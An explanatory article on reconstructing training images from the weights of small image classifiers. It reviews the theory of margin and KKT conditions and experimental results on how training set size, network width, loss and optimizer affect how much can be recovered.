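# How the size of the training set affects how many training images can be reconstructed from a neural network

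## What it means to reconstruct a training image, and how success is counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting these weights until the network gives the right answers on a collection of examples, the training set. The owner can then delete the examples and keep only the weights. Training data reconstruction means working backwards from the weights to the examples.

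Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier on a few hundred photographs and recovered dozens of them from the weights alone. They noticed that recovery became harder when they trained the same kind of network on more images. The network may hold less information about each image when it has more of them to fit, or it may hold about as much as before in a form that the recovery method can't extract.

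### A classifier for animals and vehicles

The network in that experiment classifies images as animals or vehicles. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. Each image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The letter d stands for the length of this list, and n for the number of images in the training set.

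The 3,072 values go into a first layer of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron has its own weight for each value. It multiplies the values by these weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A second layer of 1,000 neurons does the same with the first layer's outputs, but without constants. A final neuron computes a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The first layer has 3,072,000 weights and 1,000 constants, the second has 1,000,000 weights, and the final neuron has 1,000 weights, so the number of parameters, p, is 4,074,000.

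The architecture is the network's layout, meaning how many layers it has, how they connect, and how many neurons are in each hidden layer (its width, W, here 1,000). The parameters are the numbers that fill in this layout, and they are random before training. Training lowers the training loss, which measures how wrong the network is on the training set. For one image, q is the network's output multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class. It is positive when the answer is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). The loss is about 0.007 when q = 5 and about 5 when q = −5. Haim and colleagues made a million passes over the training set, each time adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. By the end, the loss was a few millionths and the network labelled every training image correctly.

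To test the effect of training set size, they trained four networks with this layout from scratch, on 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images respectively. Holding the architecture fixed means that each network has the same 4,074,000 parameters, while the training set grows from 153,600 pixel values to 3,072,000.

### Fitting the labels and storing the pictures

All four networks label every training image correctly. This is much weaker than storing the images, though people often call it memorisation. The 500 photographs consist of 1,536,000 numbers, but their labels are only 500 yes-or-no answers. A network could get every label right using whatever features happen to separate these animals from these vehicles, and keep nothing else about the pictures.

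*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of memorisation. In learning theory, the word usually refers to memorising the labels. Memorisation of the inputs is harder to establish, because demonstrating it means recovering them from the network. The two also seem to require very different network sizes. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) associates label fitting with having more parameters than training images (p > n), and reconstruction with having more parameters than there are pixel values in the whole training set (p > dn).

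So a perfect score on the training set is almost no help in judging whether the images can be reconstructed. The network trained on 50 images and the one trained on 1,000 both get that score.

### Model inversion and membership inference

Two other attacks on trained networks are easy to confuse with reconstruction.

Reconstruction here means recovering a particular training image, whereas model inversion searches for an input that drives the network's output as far as possible towards one class. If a face-recognition network has one class per person, the result may well look like that person, but if the class is "vehicle", it won't look like any particular vehicle. Haim and colleagues ran model inversion about 40,000 times on their animals-and-vehicles network, with different starting points and settings, and mostly got the same few blurry pictures, which they took to be something like class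 averages. An average vehicle shows what vehicles look like in general, and a network trained on different photographs might yield much the same picture. They also compared model inversion with their own reconstruction method on a toy problem in which the "images" were 20 points on a circle. Model inversion found 7 of the points, and their method found all 20.

Membership inference tests whether an image that the attacker already has was in the training set. This can do harm. If a hospital trained a network only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten reconstruction attacks, describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct the training images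 by running the test on every possible picture. This is infeasible in practice, because with 256 levels for each of 3,072 values, the number of possible pictures has roughly 7,400 digits.

### From candidates to a score

The method of Haim and colleagues starts from pictures of random noise and adjusts them until together they satisfy a set of equations relating the network's weights to the training images. An attacker wouldn't know the number of training images, n, so the method produces more pictures than it needs. In these experiments it produced 2n per run. The researchers ran it 100 times with different settings, so a training set of 500 images gave 100,000 pictures, which they call candidates. Some candidates turn into recognisable photographs and others stay noise.

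To work out which candidates, if any, are training images, Buzaglo and colleagues compare each training image with every candidate, after rescaling both so that overall brightness and contrast don't matter. They pick the nearest candidate. If others are almost as near (within 10 percent, for networks like this one), they average those with the nearest one, which tends to give a cleaner picture. They then stretch the result back to the normal brightness range and compute its structural similarity (SSIM) with the training image.

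SSIM comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, who wanted a measure that agrees with human judgement better than the average squared difference between pixels does. It compares two pictures one small patch at a time. Let a and b be the average brightness of the patch in each picture, s and t the standard deviations of its pixel values (a measure of contrast), and c the covariance, which is large when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Then

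SSIM = (2ab + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((a² + b² + C₁)(s² + t² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. If the patches are identical, then a = b, s = t and c = s², and the score is exactly 1. Any difference lowers it, and it goes below zero if one patch is light where the other is dark. The score for the whole picture is the average over all patches.

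For a sense of the scale, Wang and colleagues damaged a photograph of a boat in several ways, all with the same average squared error. Making the picture uniformly lighter or darker gave an SSIM of 0.99. Blurring it gave 0.71, and heavy JPEG compression 0.69. In a separate test with a much larger error, a version covered in random noise scored 0.30.

### The cut-off at 0.4

Buzaglo and colleagues call a reconstruction good if its SSIM with the training image is above 0.4. This is lenient by the standard of the boat photographs, since 0.4 is much closer to the noisy picture's score than to the blurred one's. The comparison is rough because those photographs were much larger than 32 by 32. They chose the threshold by eye, after placing their best reconstructions next to the originals in order of SSIM and seeing that almost every pair above 0.4 looked alike to a human. Some pairs below 0.4 also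 looked alike, so the threshold misses some successes. They considered LPIPS, a similarity measure built on a large image-recognition network, but that network was trained on much larger images, and they saw no clear reason to expect LPIPS to work better than SSIM on tiny ones. They call 0.4 a "rule of thumb" and regard the general problem of deciding when a candidate matches a training image as open.

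There is other evidence against relying too heavily on any single SSIM value. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) applied four attack methods to classifiers trained on five datasets and asked human annotators whether they could recognise the reconstructed images. SSIM and similar formulas correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgments, and the formulas often gave conflicting results.

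If researchers use the same arbitrary SSIM cut-off of 0.4 at every training set size, the cut-off can exaggerate a trend with n but does not by itself create one. Suppose every image reconstructed from a small training set has an SSIM of 0.45, and every image reconstructed from a larger one has an SSIM of 0.38. The count of good reconstructions drops from all of them to none, although the images are only slightly worse. It therefore helps to look at the full spread of SSIM scores, where a paper provides it, as well as the count above the cut-off.

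The procedure also uses the training images to pick out the successful candidates, and an attacker does not have those images. Wen and colleagues object to this, and allow an attack to choose among surplus candidates only if the choice makes no use of the training set. The objection is serious if one wants to know what an attacker could do. But checking candidates against the originals is a reasonable way to find out whether the weights contain the images, provided that one allows for matches that would turn up by luck or could be guessed without the network (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, give the example of an attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa from a collection that was bound to include it). Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, partly addressed the objection. They observed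 that candidates resembling real training images tend to come in clusters, since many runs arrive at the same picture. So they grouped 50,000 candidates from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images and kept one representative from each of the 150 largest groups. A considerable number of these passed the 0.4 mark, and only the final check used the training set.

### Quality, number and share

Once there is a cut-off, one can count. But "fewer images are recoverable" can mean several things, and they don't always go together. Here are some invented figures for one architecture:

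| Images in the training set (n) | Good reconstructions | Share of the training set | Average SSIM of the good ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% | 0.45 |

From the first row to the second, the number of recovered images quadruples, but the share of training images recovered falls sharply and the reconstructions get worse. The larger training set would appear to leak more if only the number were reported, and far less if only the share were. From the second row to the third, all three measures fall.

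The share of training images that can be reconstructed is useful to a person whose photograph is in the training set, because it gives the chance that a randomly chosen image can be recovered. But it can mislead as a measure of how much the network stores. Suppose a network could store exactly 40 recognisable images, however many it was trained on. Its share would be 80% at n = 50, 8% at n = 500 and 0.8% at n = 5,000, although the total amount stored stayed the same. The share should therefore fall as the training set grows for any network with limited storage. If the number of reconstructed images also falls, there must be some further reason. The network may be storing so little about each image that fewer of them clear the cut-off, or the recovery method may be starting to fail.

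Similarity scores alone aren't enough to measure success either. Wen and colleagues point out that an attack could produce a thousand pictures that all resemble the same training image. The average similarity would be high, but the attacker would have learned about only one image.

### Why it matters for privacy

Companies and researchers often publish a network's weights while keeping the training data private. Wen and colleagues write that owners do this "taking it for granted" that the data will not leak. Haim and colleagues give the example of a medical device that contains a network trained on patient records. Anyone who can read the weights from the device might be able to reconstruct some of the records. The reconstruction wouldn't have to be very good to do harm. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, note that a picture of a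 car with a legible licence plate can breach someone's privacy even if the background is all wrong. A single SSIM score for the whole image could easily fail to reflect that breach.

If large training sets protect the images in them, owners have an easy defence that also tends to make the network more accurate. Oz and colleagues list a larger training set among the simple ways to reduce the risk, but add that such measures may not work against better attacks in future. An owner who has published the weights cannot take them back when such an attack appears.

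## Why the weights can determine the images: counting equations and unknowns

The reconstruction method of Haim and colleagues relies on a theorem that once a network like theirs labels every training image correctly, further training drives its weights towards a sum with one term for each training image near the decision boundary. Someone who has the weights knows the value of this sum and can search for images that produce it. Each weight gives one equation, and each pixel value of each training image is an unknown, so a network of fixed size has fewer equations per unknown as the training set grows.

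### Where training leads

Let θ be the list of all p weights, x an image, y its class (+1 or −1) and Φ(θ; x) the network's output. Then q in the training loss log(1 + e^(−q)) is yΦ(θ; x).

The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. For the animals-and-vehicles network, the power is three. Doubling every weight doubles the first layer's outputs, quadruples the second layer's and makes the final output eight times as large. Constants in the second layer would break this scaling, so Haim and colleagues left them out.

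Suppose the network already labels every training image correctly, so every q is positive. Doubling the weights makes every q eight times as large and lowers the loss, which never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss forever by making the weights larger. Although the weights never settle at fixed values, the proportions between them, called their direction, can.

To see which direction they settle in, consider one small step of training. Gradient descent changes θ by a small multiple of

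Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(qᵢ)).

The gradient ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is a list of p numbers, one per weight, showing how much the output for image i changes when that weight changes slightly. The factor sᵢ measures how strongly image i influences the weights. It is roughly e^(−q) when q is large, so an image with q = 20 has about 22,000 times less influence than an image with q = 10. As the weights grow, all the q values grow too, and the ratio between strong and weak influences keeps increasing. Eventually only the images with the smallest q, called the margin images, matter.

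If the direction of the weights settles, later steps keep adding roughly the same mixture of gradients, and the total of these additions eventually becomes much larger than the initial weights. So θ should end up pointing in the direction of a weighted sum of the gradients at the margin images.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and after them Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a precise version of this. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in homogeneous networks of ReLU neurons (the type used in the animals-and-vehicles network). Once the network labels all the training images correctly, its weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the following problem:

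minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i.

The problem is to find the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that keep every training image's output at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Mathematicians call this a maximum-margin problem because it is equivalent to getting the largest possible outputs from weights of a given size. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum.

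### The four conditions

The conditions for a stationary point carry the names of Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, usually shortened to KKT. They extend Lagrange multipliers to problems with inequalities. There must be coefficients λ₁, ..., λₙ, one per training image, such that

1. θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ);
2. yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i;
3. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i;
4. λᵢ = 0 for every i with yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≠ 1.

Condition 1, stationarity, makes reconstruction possible because it equates the weights with a weighted sum of gradients at the training images. Condition 2 repeats the constraint that every training image has an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Condition 3 means that each image can shift the weights only towards classifying that image correctly.

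Condition 4 gives a coefficient of zero to every image off the margin. If an image has an output of 3 on the correct side, its constraint isn't holding the weights in place, because they could shrink a little and the output would still be above 1. The images with an output of exactly 1 stop the weights from shrinking. If the owner deleted the image with an output of 3 from the training set, the same θ would still satisfy all the conditions. That image contributes nothing to the sum in condition 1, so a method that works from condition 1 cannot recover it.

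Haim and colleagues use only conditions 1 and 3. The other two refer to an output of exactly 1, but a real network stops somewhere along its endless growth, with its margin images at some output that the attacker doesn't know. Conditions 1 and 3 hold at any scale, provided that the coefficients change to match. The method assigns half of its 2n candidates to each class, and adjusts the candidates and their coefficients to minimise

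‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

plus a penalty for negative coefficients and a penalty for pixel values outside the valid range. If the network has fully converged, the true training images bring this total to zero, with coefficients of zero for the spare candidates.

### How the images enter the weights

The link between the images and the weights is most direct in the first layer. The gradient of the output with respect to a first-layer neuron's 3,072 incoming weights is the image multiplied by a single number (the sensitivity of the output to that neuron's input). By condition 1, each neuron's incoming weights are therefore a weighted sum of the margin images, and the proportions differ across the layer's 1,000 neurons.

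The training images usually aren't visible in the blends. Haim and colleagues displayed all 1,000 sets of incoming weights as pictures, and no more than three or four resembled a training image, although their method recovered dozens from the same network. The method has to unmix the blends, and the equations from the other layers help determine the proportions.

### The version with weight decay

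Convergence to the maximum-margin problem can be extremely slow. Buzaglo and colleagues warn that even after a million iterations a network may still be too far from a stationary point for reconstruction to work. They derived a similar equation for networks trained with weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. The total to minimise is

Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ) + (μ/2)‖θ‖²,

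where ℓ can be any differentiable loss and μ sets the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, the derivative of this total with respect to θ is zero, and rearranging gives

θ = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), where cᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/μ

and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for image i. This has the same form as condition 1. But it needs neither a homogeneous network nor endless training, only a training run that has reached a point where the gradient of the total is close to zero.

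If the loss is the squared error (Φ − y)², the coefficients are cᵢ = 2(yᵢ − Φ(θ; xᵢ))/μ, so each image is weighted in proportion to how far the network's output is from its target. With the logistic loss used for the animals-and-vehicles network, the coefficient shrinks exponentially as q grows, so images near the decision boundary dominate again, although no coefficient is exactly zero.

### Counting

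Condition 1 equates two lists of p numbers, so it supplies p equations. Each of the n training images has d unknown pixel values and one unknown coefficient, which makes n(d + 1) unknowns. The ratio p / (n(d + 1)) is the number of parameters per unknown. For the animals-and-vehicles network, p = 4,074,000 and d + 1 = 3,073:

| Training images (n) | Unknowns | Parameters per unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
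| 10 | 30,730 | 133 |
| 50 | 153,650 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 307,300 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 1,536,500 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 3,073,000 | 1.33 |
| 1,326 | 4,074,798 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 15,365,000 | 0.27 |

Haim and colleagues used a version of this count as an intuitive reason to expect the weights to contain enough information to determine the images. In *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the equations alone can't identify the training set when there are fewer equations than unknowns, because one can generally change the images and still satisfy every equation. They see this as consistent with the finding that smaller training sets give more and better reconstructions.

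I think of the count as a rough guide only, for reasons that pull in both directions.

The search uses 2n candidates, which doubles the unknowns. The unknowns then outnumber the equations above about 663 training images, and at n = 1,000 there are only 0.66 equations per unknown. However, only margin images have nonzero coefficients, so only their unknowns matter. If 400 of the 1,000 images lie on the margin, they have 1,229,200 unknowns in total, which gives 3.3 equations per unknown.

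The count also suggests that reconstruction fails suddenly at one training set size, but the measured decline starts at much smaller sizes. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered at most 8 percent of 500 images, even though there were 2.65 equations per unknown. Iurada and colleagues do find a threshold close to the predicted one, at p = dn, but in a simpler kind of network. One plausible reason for a gradual decline is that the equations hold only approximately, because training stops after a finite time. The errors have a good chance of averaging out when there are 133 equations per unknown, but very little chance when there are 1.33.

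p is only an upper limit on the number of useful equations. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) shows that the number can be far lower when the owner trains with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. An idealised form of Adam leads to a margin problem that minimises the size of the largest weight instead of the sum of squares. At a solution, nearly all the weights can have the same maximum size. For each of those, stationarity constrains only the sign of the matching entry in the sum of gradients. Only the remaining weights give equations, and under a technical assumption there are no more of these weights than margin images. With 500 margin images, a network with the same 4,074,000 weights would give at most 500 equations for 1,536,500 unknowns.

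Their experiments fit this analysis. They trained networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images until the loss was below 10⁻⁸, reconstructed images from each network, and averaged the SSIM of the 30 best matches. The average was 0.62 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.15 for Adam.

### A surplus of equations can still leave many solutions

A system of independent linear equations has a unique solution when there are as many equations as unknowns. The reconstruction equations, however, are nonlinear in the images, and many may be redundant.

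Shen and colleagues give two examples with two-layer networks. If the neurons are linear, meaning that they output their input unchanged, the images enter the equations only through the sum Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. This sum consists of d numbers, however many neurons the network has, and countless sets of images share it. If the neurons square their input, the images enter only through the matrix Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. Replacing two images x₁ and x₂ from the same class, with equal coefficients, with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 would leave the matrix unchanged.

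For neurons that raise their input to the third power or higher, the paper proves that the equations determine the margin images if the images are linearly independent and of equal length and the network is wide enough. With cubing neurons and d = 3,072 values per image, the theorem requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or about 4.7 million. It doesn't cover ReLU neurons, so it doesn't establish whether the equations determine the images for the networks in the reconstruction experiments.

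*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct other sets of images that satisfy the same conditions for ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given image. As long as an image changes without switching any neuron, the gradient ∇Φ(θ; x) equals Ax + c, where A is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed list of numbers. So any such change that preserves the weighted average of the images also preserves the weighted sum of their gradients.

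This allows two operations. The first merges two images that have the same class and activate the same neurons, replacing them with their weighted average and adding their coefficients. The second splits an image in two by moving one copy in some direction ν and the other in the opposite direction. For example, an image x with coefficient 3 can be replaced with x + ν, with coefficient 2, and x − 2ν, with coefficient 1. Since 2(x + ν) + 1(x − 2ν) = 3x, the sum in condition 1 doesn't change, provided that both copies activate the same neurons as x.

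Splitting gives infinitely many solutions even when there are many more equations than unknowns. With 50 training images and 100 candidates, there are about 13 equations per unknown, but an attacker could still split every training image by any amount within a continuous range of small values. The split sets contain more images than the original, so the solution could still be unique for an attacker who knows n. But Haim and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know n, and they use 2n candidates, which is exactly enough for a set in which every image has been split.

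The next question is how far the copies can move. For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues prove that there is no limit if the training images fail to span the whole input space. In that case some direction ν is at right angles to all of them. Each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training images, so they are at right angles to ν as well, and moving an image along ν changes no neuron's input. The copies can move as far as one likes without switching a neuron, and they stay on the margin, so an attacker who knows the output at the margin can't tell them from the real images. (The same reasoning works for the three-layer network, since its first-layer weights are also sums of training images.)

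Fewer than 3,072 images can never span a space of 3,072 dimensions, so this non-uniqueness affects every training set of up to 1,000 images in the experiments of Haim and colleagues. If a larger set does span the space, the alternative solutions that Refael and colleagues guarantee are only a limited distance from the training images, though the distance is greater when the images lie close to a flat subspace. The non-uniqueness is therefore greatest for small training sets, which give the best reconstructions, so it can't be what makes reconstruction harder as n grows.

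### Starting the search far from the data

A search may not end at a distant solution, even though such solutions exist. To test this, Refael and colleagues drew 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate, and trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on them until the loss was about 10⁻⁷. This setup gives about two equations per unknown. They then ran the reconstruction with candidates that started on spheres of various radii, and measured how far the five best ended up from the training points.

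The error grew as the starting radius moved away from the true one. Yet every run brought the quantity it was minimising to between 330 and 332, so an attacker couldn't have used that value to pick out the good runs. An exact solution would have scored zero, so none of the runs found one of the exact alternatives in the theorem. They may instead have become stuck in poor solutions.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 images and the three-layer network of Haim and colleagues. The experiment shifted every pixel value by a constant that the attacker doesn't know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and many looked like averages of several images. With a shift of 5, reconstruction failed entirely.

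This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Refael and colleagues didn't retrain the network on the shifted images. They adjusted the constants in the first layer so that the old network gave the same outputs on the shifted images as on the originals. This adjustment doesn't necessarily preserve condition 1. Each neuron's incoming weights should be a blend of the shifted images, but they are still a blend of the originals. The reconstruction may have failed because the shifted images didn't satisfy the equations, regardless of what the attacker knew about them.

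### Longer training

Refael and colleagues also conclude that training a network for longer makes it less susceptible to this attack. Their argument concerns networks that satisfy condition 1 only up to some error ε. In such a network, a neuron's incoming weights may have a small component, of size at most ε, in a direction ν perpendicular to the training images. Moving an image along ν will eventually switch the neuron on or off, but only after a distance of at least the neuron's input divided by ε. Longer training reduces ε, so the alternative images can lie further from the training images.

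That statement is about where other solutions exist, and none of their experiments varied the length of training. Measurements elsewhere don't show that longer training gives much protection against reconstruction. Haim and colleagues reported that longer training improved their reconstructions, though they also got images of very similar quality from a network trained for 10,000 passes instead of a million. Habani and colleagues trained networks to a loss below 10⁻⁸ and still got an average SSIM of 0.62 for the 30 best matches at n = 100. They had no less-trained network at n = 100 for comparison, so this shows only that very long training doesn't prevent reconstruction.

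### What prior knowledge adds

If many sets of images satisfy the equations, something else has to select among them. Haim and colleagues used a penalty on pixel values outside the valid range and starting noise at a suitable scale, which they found by trying many settings. The penalty excludes very distant solutions, because an image that has moved far enough in any direction leaves the valid range, but it doesn't exclude nearby ones.

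Habani and colleagues measured the effect of such penalties at n = 500. For ordinary gradient descent on the animals-and-vehicles task, the average SSIM of the 30 best matches was 0.229 without any penalty, 0.234 with the range penalty, and 0.254 when they added penalties that favour smooth images and dark backgrounds. For Muon, a newer optimiser that gave the best reconstructions in that comparison, the average was 0.551 without a penalty. So an attacker can reconstruct recognisable images without explicit assumptions about pixels, but still has to choose a starting scale, which Refael and colleagues also count as prior knowledge.

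A higher score doesn't always mean better recovery, either. The full set of penalties raised Adam's average from 0.138 to 0.238, but Habani and colleagues attribute the increase to candidates that looked more like natural images in general, not to the recovery of particular images.

Refael and colleagues propose secretly shifting the training data as a defence, but concede that an attacker might be able to infer the data's range from the network. For ordinary photographs, anyone can guess the range of pixel values. Knowledge about images could also make reconstruction possible beyond the point where the ratio in the table reaches 1, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so 3,072 pixel values amount to fewer than 3,072 independent unknowns.

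### Guarantees for shallow networks

In a few cases, the conditions provably reveal training data. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy all four conditions exactly.

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove their reconstruction result for networks whose input is a single number. The graph of such a network's output is a line with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Margin points lie where the graph is at the margin's height, above or below zero. Two neighbouring straight pieces contain at most four such places, unless a piece runs flat along the margin, and the paper proves that at least one of them is a training point. Where a piece does run flat there, they look for training points at the kinks. This gives a finite list of candidates, at least a quarter of which are training points,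 regardless of the size of the training set or the width of the network.

This guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows the output at the margin, that the weights are a local minimum of the margin problem, and that at least one neuron is on for every training point. The quarter is a share of the candidates, not of the training set, so the list of candidates could miss most of the training points.

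For inputs with many dimensions, the proof covers only membership, meaning whether a given point was in the training set. If the training points are nearly at right angles to one another, then with high probability all of them lie on the margin, while a fresh point from the same source gives a much smaller output. An attacker who already has a point can therefore check whether it was used in training by running it through the network. The proof applies only to small training sets. For points spread evenly over a sphere, the number of training points n has to grow more slowly than √d / log d, where d is the number of dimensions, and √3,072 is only about 55. Simulations suggest that the effect extends somewhat further than the proof. With 20 training points in 100 dimensions, nearly all of 5,000 fresh points fell below the margin, and in 20 dimensions about 80 percent did.

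The membership test doesn't solve the problem of multiple solutions, because the alternative images that Refael and colleagues construct also lie on the margin and would pass the test. In a revised version of their paper, Smorodinsky and colleagues reply that the existence of such alternatives doesn't prove safety, because the argument doesn't rule out an attacker obtaining the missing prior knowledge.

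## Experiments that train one small classifier on more and more images

The equation count suggests that reconstruction should get harder as the training set grows, but it doesn't show how quickly, or whether the number of images recovered falls as well as the share of the training set recovered. To find out, Haim and colleagues trained the same small classifier on four training sets of different sizes and ran the same reconstruction method on each network. Buzaglo and colleagues used five training sets, and also varied the width of the network and the loss.

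### Four training sets

Haim and colleagues trained four networks, on 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images. For each network, they plotted one point per training image, with the network's output for that image on the horizontal axis and the SSIM of its best reconstruction on the vertical axis. The good reconstructions came from images on the margin, as the theory predicts. They concluded from the four plots that more training images make reconstruction harder. The experiment establishes this, but they gave no counts or average scores that would show how large the effect is.

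They also printed the 45 best reconstructions from each of these networks next to the originals. A reader comparing these panels by eye would underestimate any decline with larger training sets, because 45 images are 45 percent of a training set of 100 but only 4.5 percent of a training set of 1,000.

The four networks' accuracy on new images rose with n, from 72 percent to 74, 78 and 79 percent. Their final training loss also rose, from 1.5 millionths at n = 50 to 2.0, 4.0 and 5.5 millionths, although all four had trained for a million passes. A higher loss might mean that the networks with more images were further from a stationary point, which would make the reconstruction equations less accurate. But it is unclear whether the reported values are sums over the images, which is how the paper defines the loss, or averages. If they are sums, the loss per image fell from 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.5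 × 10⁻⁹, and if they are averages, it rose almost fourfold. In either case, the loss measures how confidently the network classifies its training images, which is only indirectly related to how well the weights satisfy the equations.

### Sixty networks

Buzaglo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of W neurons each, again to tell animals from vehicles. They trained one network for every combination of five training set sizes (n from 10 to 500), six widths (W from 5 to 1,000) and two losses (logistic and squared error). For the reconstructions, they used the weight-decay version of the equation. The networks learned something about the task, since those with the logistic loss misclassified 23 to 31 percent of new images, compared with 50 percent for similar networks with random weights.

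The tables give the number of good reconstructions (SSIM above 0.4), with the share of the training set in brackets. The first is for the logistic loss:

| Width (W) | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 (40%) | 4 (8%) | 3 (3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 9 (18%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50 | 10 (100%) | 22 (44%) | 23 (23%) | 9 (3.0%) | 12 (2.4%) |
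| 100 | 10 (100%) | 23 (46%) | 28 (28%) | 27 (9.0%) | 21 (4.2%) |
| 500 | 10 (100%) | 27 (54%) | 38 (38%) | 43 (14.3%) | 36 (7.2%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (100%) | 26 (52%) | 40 (40%) | 54 (18.0%) | 49 (9.8%) |

The second is for the squared error:

| Width (W) | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 (40%) | 3 (6%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10 | 7 (70%) | 10 (20%) | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
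| 50 | 10 (100%) | 25 (50%) | 29 (29%) | 5 (1.7%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| 100 | 10 (100%) | 31 (62%) | 33 (33%) | 20 (6.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |
| 500 | 10 (100%) | 31 (62%) | 49 (49%) | 31 (10.3%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (100%) | 34 (68%) | 48 (48%) | 35 (11.7%) | 17 (3.4%) |

With 10 training images, the method recovers all of them from networks that have at least 10 neurons per layer if they were trained with the logistic loss, or at least 50 if they were trained with squared error. With 500 training images, the best result is 49 images (9.8 percent), from the widest network trained with the logistic loss. The paper's text gives the maximum as 8 percent, which disagrees with its grid of results. The 8 percent figure would match another network in the paper with the same widths, also trained on 500 images, which yielded 40 good reconstructions.

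### Number and share along a row

In each row, the architecture is fixed and the training set grows. The share of training images reconstructed falls along every row until it reaches zero or the row ends, but the number reconstructed can rise. With the logistic loss and W = 1,000, the number rises from 10 to 26, 40 and 54, then falls to 49. With the squared error at the same width, it peaks at 48 for n = 100, then falls to 35 and 17.

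Buzaglo and colleagues write that Haim and colleagues found networks trained on fewer images to be more susceptible to reconstruction "in terms of both quantity and quality". The grid supports this for the share of training images reconstructed, but for the number it depends on the network's width and the training set sizes compared. The widest logistic network yields twice as many images when it is trained on 300 as when it is trained on 50. With the logistic loss, the number is highest at n = 10 for W = 10, at n = 100 for W = 50 and W = 100, and at n = 300 for the two widest networks. An experimenter who tried only wide networks and up to 300 images would conclude that more images can be reconstructed when the training set is larger.

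Differences of a few images probably mean little, because the grid has only one value per cell and no error bars. At W = 50 with the logistic loss, the number of reconstructed images even rises from 9 at n = 300 to 12 at n = 500, against the general trend. The drop from 54 to 49 could therefore easily be chance, but the drop from 48 to 17 is much harder to explain that way.

The logistic row for W = 100 shows 23, 28, 27 and 21 reconstructed images as n goes from 50 to 500, which is close to what we would expect if the network had a fixed storage capacity. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest another explanation for such a plateau, which is that the number of margin images a network needs to classify its training set doesn't change much as the set grows. The method can only recover margin images, so the number recovered would level off however much the network could store.

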